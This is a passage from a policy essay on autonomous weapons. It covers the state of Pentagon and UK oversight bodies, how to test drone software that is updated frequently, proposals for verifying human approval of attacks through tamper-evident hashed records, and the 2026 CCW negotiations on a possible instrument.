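Some of the offices meant to help with this work have been short of people or attention. By April 2026 the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan for responsible AI, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), which describes the GAO's October audit. A council meant to bring together officials from across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the Pentagon told the auditors that more collaboration could have helped with problems they had during the gap.

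The council has met again since, but it still has no charter that sets how often it should meet. It doesn't test or approve weapons, so a missed meeting is less serious than a missed test. But when the council doesn't meet, one team may spend months on a problem that another has already solved, such as how to monitor a system after an update.

Britain's Ministry of Defence set up an outside panel, the AI Ethics Advisory Panel, in 2021 to give expert advice and criticism. The panel had no power to make decisions. Its members came from universities, industry and campaign groups, and included Mariarosaria Taddeo, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, and Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, an organisation named after the treaty provision. The panel helped to write the ministry's ethical principles for AI and later commented on draft policies and real case studies, according to the ministry's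 *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

The Ministry of Defence says its AI Ethics Advisory Panel meets several times a year. In 2025 the panel met in February and did not meet again until 3 December. *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that members asked for more frequent meetings, and officials promised to draw up a schedule. The panel has reportedly not met since, and Drone Wars UK says the ministry has replaced it with an AI Expert Advisory Group.

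At that last meeting, members told the ministry to make sure people have ways to disagree with a machine. They also suggested that commanders record where different AI systems had influenced many small decisions and how anyone had checked them. Such a record might have helped at Minab, where the error was in an old database entry and not in the final order.

The panel never reviewed individual weapons, so weapons will go through the same checks before they are fielded. But ministers are losing a group of informed critics just as they reconsider how much human involvement to require. The new group could do the same job if its members are as independent and the ministry publishes the group's minutes.

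### One slow review or many quick ones

Hegseth wants the existing checks to go faster. Wood and Hamilton doubt that reducing bureaucracy can solve the underlying problem with software that learns from data. An army at war has good reason to retrain such software on recent footage, and even a small change to the data can alter its behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. Testing one version for a review may take longer than the maker takes to produce the next.

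Frequent updates limit how much testing each version of a system can receive. At ten trials a day, 300 trials take 30 days. If the maker releases a new version every two weeks, testers can complete only 140 trials of each one, and even if the system passes them all, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 2%. Testers could combine results from several versions only by assuming that the updates made no difference, which the trials are supposed to test.

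Another drawback of a single review at the end of development, Wood and Hamilton point out, is that if it uncovers a defect, the maker has to correct every later version already built on the faulty one. They propose that legal and operational advisers work inside defence companies and comment while engineers are still designing the weapon, so that review is continuous. An adviser might notice in the first month that the munition would continue after losing its link, when engineers could correct this in an afternoon.

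Wood and Hamilton's argument about timing is persuasive, but their safeguard is weaker, because companies would decide when to ask for advice, and a careless one might not ask at all. An adviser who has spent a year helping to design a weapon may also find it hard to conclude that the army shouldn't buy it. Wood and Hamilton mean the advisers to support the official reviews, not replace them, so someone outside the company would still have to make the final decision.

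Frequent reviews can be quick if they focus on what changed. A maker could keep the approval step in a separate program, so that updates to the recognition software can't alter it. After each update, testers would confirm that this program was identical to the version they had already examined, then rerun a fixed set of trials with approval withheld. A computer could do most of this overnight. The army would still need longer flight tests every few months, because small changes can add up.

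New recognition software can make a human approval step less protective even if the step itself is unchanged. If the software marks the wrong vehicle, the munition will still wait for approval as promised, but the operator may approve an attack on that vehicle. Some of the tests repeated after a software change therefore have to include the operators as well as the munition.

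## Checking another state's limits, and the attempt to agree on them

An army can test its own approval step, but a foreign government, a UN panel or a journalist usually sees only the result of an attack. The same model of drone can fly the same path and leave the same crater whether a pilot aimed it at a truck or it found the truck by itself. The difference may be one click at a console 20 km away, and the attacking army holds any record of that click.

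Even a state that does require a person to approve every attack can't easily prove it, so outsiders have little more reason to trust its declared limit than a false one.

### What investigators can find after an attack

In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025), Kallenborn proposes looking for violations in the debris and data of real attacks instead of in factories. The table lists the main kinds of evidence, most of which he discusses.

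| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Video | That an operator marked a target on the screen | What happened in attacks whose video the army kept back |
| Wreckage | Whether the weapon had a receiver, and a computer able to recognise objects | Which mode it was in |
| Software | What it could recognise, and whether it could attack without approval | Whether anyone used that ability, unless a log survived |
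| Radio signals | Whether the weapon and its operator were in contact | What they exchanged, if the signal was encrypted |
| Speed and numbers | That a reaction was too fast, or a swarm too large, for people to direct | Who directed a slower or smaller attack |
| Testimony | What operators did and commanders ordered | Whether the witness is accurate and honest |
| Official records | Who approved what, and when | Whether the army altered or withheld some of them |

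Most of this evidence is better for ruling out human approval than for confirming it. A drone that can't receive commands can't have waited for approval in flight, which is why the missing antennas at Zaporizhzhia mattered, but a drone with a receiver may or may not have waited. If a gun fires 100 milliseconds after its target comes into view, nobody approved that shot, because no person reacts that fast. If it fires after five seconds, an operator may have approved the shot, or the gun may only have been programmed to wait.

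Even these clues can mislead. A fibre-optic drone gives off no radio signal, although a pilot controls it throughout. Hundreds of drones moving together are probably too many for individual pilots, but they could be following GPS routes that people entered beforehand. Kallenborn also treats the absence of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that a drone can't act autonomously. That is reasonable for a drone that has to recognise trucks on video, but the Harpy could find and attack radars by itself long before such chips existed.

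Investigators also have to obtain the evidence. Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and the wreckage usually lands among the people under attack, who have their own reasons to blame a machine. The side under suspicion holds the records that would settle most cases, and the dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya remains unresolved because investigators don't have those records.

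### Why a setting is harder to check than a missile

Arms inspectors are good at counting large objects such as missiles and tanks, which take a factory to build and are hard to hide in quantity. Under the now defunct Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, states exchanged photographs of each type of tank, with its weight and gun calibre, so that inspectors could recognise it.

A mode that lets a drone attack without approval is part of its software, so inspectors can't measure it as they could a weapon's weight or calibre. Even if an inspector read a drone's entire software and found no such mode, the army could load a different version the next day, and the inspection would not cover its other drones. Few armies would allow such an inspection, since an enemy might learn from the code how to jam or deceive the weapon.

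Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, conclude that proving the absence of an autonomous option in software is "virtually impossible". The two physicists wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who favour a ban on autonomous weapons. A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be much easier to check, because inspectors could look for guns and bomb bays. But around 40 countries had armed drones by 2024 (Altmann, 2024, *Verification Is Possible*), and they won't give them up soon.

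Gubrud and Altmann think a large secret programme would be hard to hide, because a powerful autonomous weapon needs extensive testing in its autonomous mode. Their argument is convincing for a swarm designed to destroy an enemy's major weapons, but less convincing for a cheap drone. Hobbyists have built paintball turrets that aim and fire by themselves, and an army at war can test its drones at the front.

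### A sealed record of each decision

Gubrud and Altmann's answer is to check afterwards what people did with a weapon instead of trying to prove beforehand what it can do. They assume a treaty under which a person must select every target and order every attack, with an organisation to oversee it. Each attack would go through these steps:

1. The console records the video and data on the operator's screen, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. Those two people might carry the codes on physical keys, without which the weapon would not work.
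2. Software turns the record into a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed a single bit of the record. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the record.
3. A "glass box" at the console stores the hash and the time of the order to attack. Unlike a black box, it uses hardware and software that anyone may examine.
4. A second glass box on the weapon notes when it fires and stores a hash of the weapon's own data. The console also sends its hash and time to this box over the control link.
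5. Inspectors visit periodically, check the boxes and copy the hashes. The state keeps the records themselves.
6. If there is good reason to suspect that a machine made an attack alone, the organisation asks the state for the record, computes its hash and compares the two.

Suppose a drone launches a missile at 14:02:09, and its box holds a hash from a console with a time of 14:02:05. The console was therefore in contact with the drone, and the order came before the shot. If the state later handed over a video edited to show a longer look at the target, the video's hash would not match the recorded one. A spy who stole all the organisation's hashes would learn nothing useful about the attacks.

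Altmann's 2024 version adds that the organisation would wait for disclosure until the information no longer mattered to the fighting, perhaps months but probably not much more than a year. It could choose attacks to check at random or because something looked suspicious, such as a swarm that split into more independent groups than the available operators could have controlled.

Random checks could detect even rare violations. If 1% of a state's recorded attacks lacked proper approval, a random sample of 100 records would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance.

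### What the records would miss

A state that meant to cheat would probably not record those attacks. It could use unregistered weapons, and inspectors would then need wreckage or a witness to discover that an attack was missing from the files.

Jamming can leave an honest state with an incomplete record of an attack. In the 2013 design, the console's hash reaches the weapon just after it fires. This works for a drone that launches a missile and flies home, but a loitering munition has already exploded by then. Altmann would have such a weapon send its data to the control station immediately before the strike, but if a jammer cuts the link 500 metres from the target, the last part never arrives. The record could still show that a pilot marked a vehicle, but not whether the munition hit that vehicle or another one.

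Forgery is hard to rule out because a hash proves only that nobody has changed a record since the box stored the hash. An army could let software choose the targets and have a soldier press the button whenever the console lit up, and every record would be genuine. The records would at least show how long the soldier looked, which outsiders don't know about Lavender. An army more determined to cheat could feed staged video to the console. Altmann admits that researchers have not yet studied cheating systematically.

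Gubrud and Altmann set a demanding standard for approving an attack. The commander must have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and must otherwise hold fire. No government has promised anything like this for its weapons in general. A record of what was on the commander's screen would help to check compliance, but couldn't show what the commander understood.

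Armed forces would also worry about secrecy. A year-old video can still show how well a camera works at night or how a crew searches a road. Gubrud and Altmann suggest that a state could reveal only selected details, but if the whole record has a single hash, inspectors need the whole record to check it. Engineers could avoid this problem by hashing the record in many small pieces, so that a state could prove the time of an order without handing over the video.

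Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks. That seems right for large drones that return to base, but doubtful for the cheap drones that Russia and Ukraine have each built by the million. A tamper-proof box on each cheap drone could cost as much as its guidance module, and inspectors could never visit them all. Putting boxes only on the consoles would be more practical but would prove less.

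In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann claim that records, inspections and national intelligence together would leave no state willing to risk cheating for "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". Those benefits look less hypothetical now that jamming stops so many piloted drones. Still, the scheme could be useful without catching every cheat. Altmann points out that states could start without a treaty by giving hashes of their records to a trusted intermediary. A government could do this alone to help others believe its declared limit, and could later answer an accusation with a record it could prove it hadn't edited.

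### The text that experts agreed in September 2026

The negotiations in Geneva have focused on what the rules should be, and much less on how to check compliance. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single government can block what the rest want.

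From 2024 to 2026 the parties' expert group spent 30 days of formal meetings on the "elements of an instrument", meaning the possible contents of an agreement whose legal status they left open. The group adopted its report on 4 September. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result a week later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. The elements

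- describe which weapons they cover
- affirm that the law of armed conflict applies, and set out related prohibitions
- require control and human judgment
- list ways to reduce risk from a weapon's design to its use
- deal with responsibility and accountability.

None of this binds anyone. The chair's summary mentions no inspectors, though France's delegate spoke of "verification measures" without describing them.

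The new description of the weapons is broader than the American definition, under which the military's intentions can make a weapon semi-autonomous. According to a United Nations transcript of the expert group's last day, the chair explained that the description depends on what a weapon "is capable of", not on its purpose. The Super aEgis II would then count as a lethal autonomous weapon even if all its owners required human approval. But the text seems to follow the US in excluding weapons sent against one formation that people have identified.

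The paragraphs on human control were more contentious. The chair changed "human judgment and control" in an earlier draft to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that Israel welcomed the new order because it thought the old one could suggest that people must control a weapon continuously while it operates. Britain argued that control by people is only part of the control an armed force needs. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the change because the text still made clear that humans exercise the control.

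Ireland proposed that people keep the ability to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that nobody could do this in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. The objection is fair for a system like Trophy, but the group could have exempted such defences, as Gubrud and Altmann's proposal does. The ICRC told the group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, not necessarily the weapon itself, and it did not ask for continuous control.

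Italy's delegate said afterwards that the agreed text lets people exercise judgment and control directly or indirectly. On that reading, an officer who sets a search area, a time limit and a target profile would probably satisfy the text. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text does not require constant human control, create a new legal standard or oblige anyone to share source code.

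### What the United States and Russia removed

On 26 September the Washington Post reported that the US and Russia had forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). RTVI, a Russian-language broadcaster, gives more of the Post's account, which cites documents and three people familiar with the talks. Over about 15 hours on the last day, American and Russian diplomats also removed requirements for "predictable" and "reliable" operation and a duty to consider ethics. The UN had switched off its cameras, and observers from campaign groups had to leave. The US and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and amendments came too fast for small delegations to follow. Neither government answered the Post's questions.

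Other evidence supports much of this. Austria told the September meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on applying human judgment. Human Rights Watch had separately reported that predictability and reliability had been deleted from the text.

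The claim about human review of targets rests mainly on the Post's sources, and the deleted rule may have been weaker than it sounds. During the final week, the ICRC observed that two of the draft's control measures already used the word "can", so a user had to be able to take certain steps but did not have to take them. If the deleted rule was one of these, an army could have complied without a person approving each target.

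The Post also noted that the Pentagon's current directive contains provisions similar to those the US helped remove. American diplomats may have objected only to putting these provisions in an international text. They may also have wanted to avoid endorsing rules the Pentagon was about to rewrite. Publicly, the US praised the group's "tremendous progress" on the human element.

### Two more years of talks

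The CCW's parties met for their Review Conference in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports.

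Under the new mandate, the expert group will work in 2027 and 2028 on an instrument about how the existing law of armed conflict applies to these weapons. In 2028 it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement". The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

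Governments that want a treaty argue that armies are already using these weapons and that, without one, each country will interpret the law in its own way. Austria, Panama, South Africa and Switzerland called for negotiations in September. France said it could accept a mandate to negotiate but would compromise to keep every country's support.

Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It holds that existing law fully applies, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. India wants more discussion and warns against stigmatising the technology. Turkey has consistently opposed using the group's work as the basis for a treaty. The US asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply. Britain used to consider existing law sufficient but has now joined the consensus on preparing an instrument, according to UA.News'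 *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. China called for a mandate acceptable to all without saying whether it should lead to binding rules.

Existing law applies, but it doesn't settle how much a person has to do, and Russia would leave that question to each state. Russia's position therefore protects a government's freedom to loosen its declared limit as much as it protects the law.

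The ICRC wants binding rules that contain more restrictions than the experts agreed on. Before the September session, its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also proposed that other autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank stays a military object, but a civilian bus that is a lawful target while carrying soldiers may no longer be one by the time a drone finds it.

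Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control. With Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch (2026), it had asked the conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

Measures of support for a treaty vary. In August the coalition counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the experts' draft, and more than 95 backed a treaty at the November conference, Anews reports. In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. At least 35 of those states must be outside the CCW, which has only 128 parties.

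Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly as an alternative, which could start negotiations by majority vote. But Russia and the US could decline to join the resulting treaty. Although South Africa wants negotiations, it warned in September against moving them out of the CCW because that might divide the countries involved.

### What an agreement would add without inspectors

States often agree to limits that nobody inspects. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University, examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann point to the bans on expanding bullets, blinding lasers and fragments that X-rays can't detect, which states regularly respect although the agreements contain no compliance measures. These examples are encouraging, but an army loses little by giving up such weapons,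 whereas it could lose many of its attacks by insisting on human approval under heavy jamming.

A binding agreement would still change a declared limit in several ways. A minister could no longer drop the limit with a new policy paper, because leaving a treaty normally requires formal notice to the other parties. Lawyers reviewing a weapon would have to check it against the agreed rule, so the limit would no longer appear mainly in a maker's brochure. If the treaty required national laws, as Gubrud and Altmann propose, a soldier told to switch off an approval step could refuse and report the order. Independent groups could collect evidence on whether states met a common standard, as they already do for landmines and cluster munitions.

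Even a non-binding text could help a little if states used it to compare what they do. The US and India have both suggested exchanging information about national practice. A government that described its approval rules to others would find it harder to relax them unnoticed, though it could choose to describe them vaguely.

If an agreement simply repeated the September elements, a state that had promised human approval for every target could switch to approving a search area and still comply. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would be stricter and easier to check. Investigators who found "person" among the targets in a captured drone's software would have evidence of a breach without knowing who was at the console. They would first have to rule out that the software recognised people in order to avoid them.
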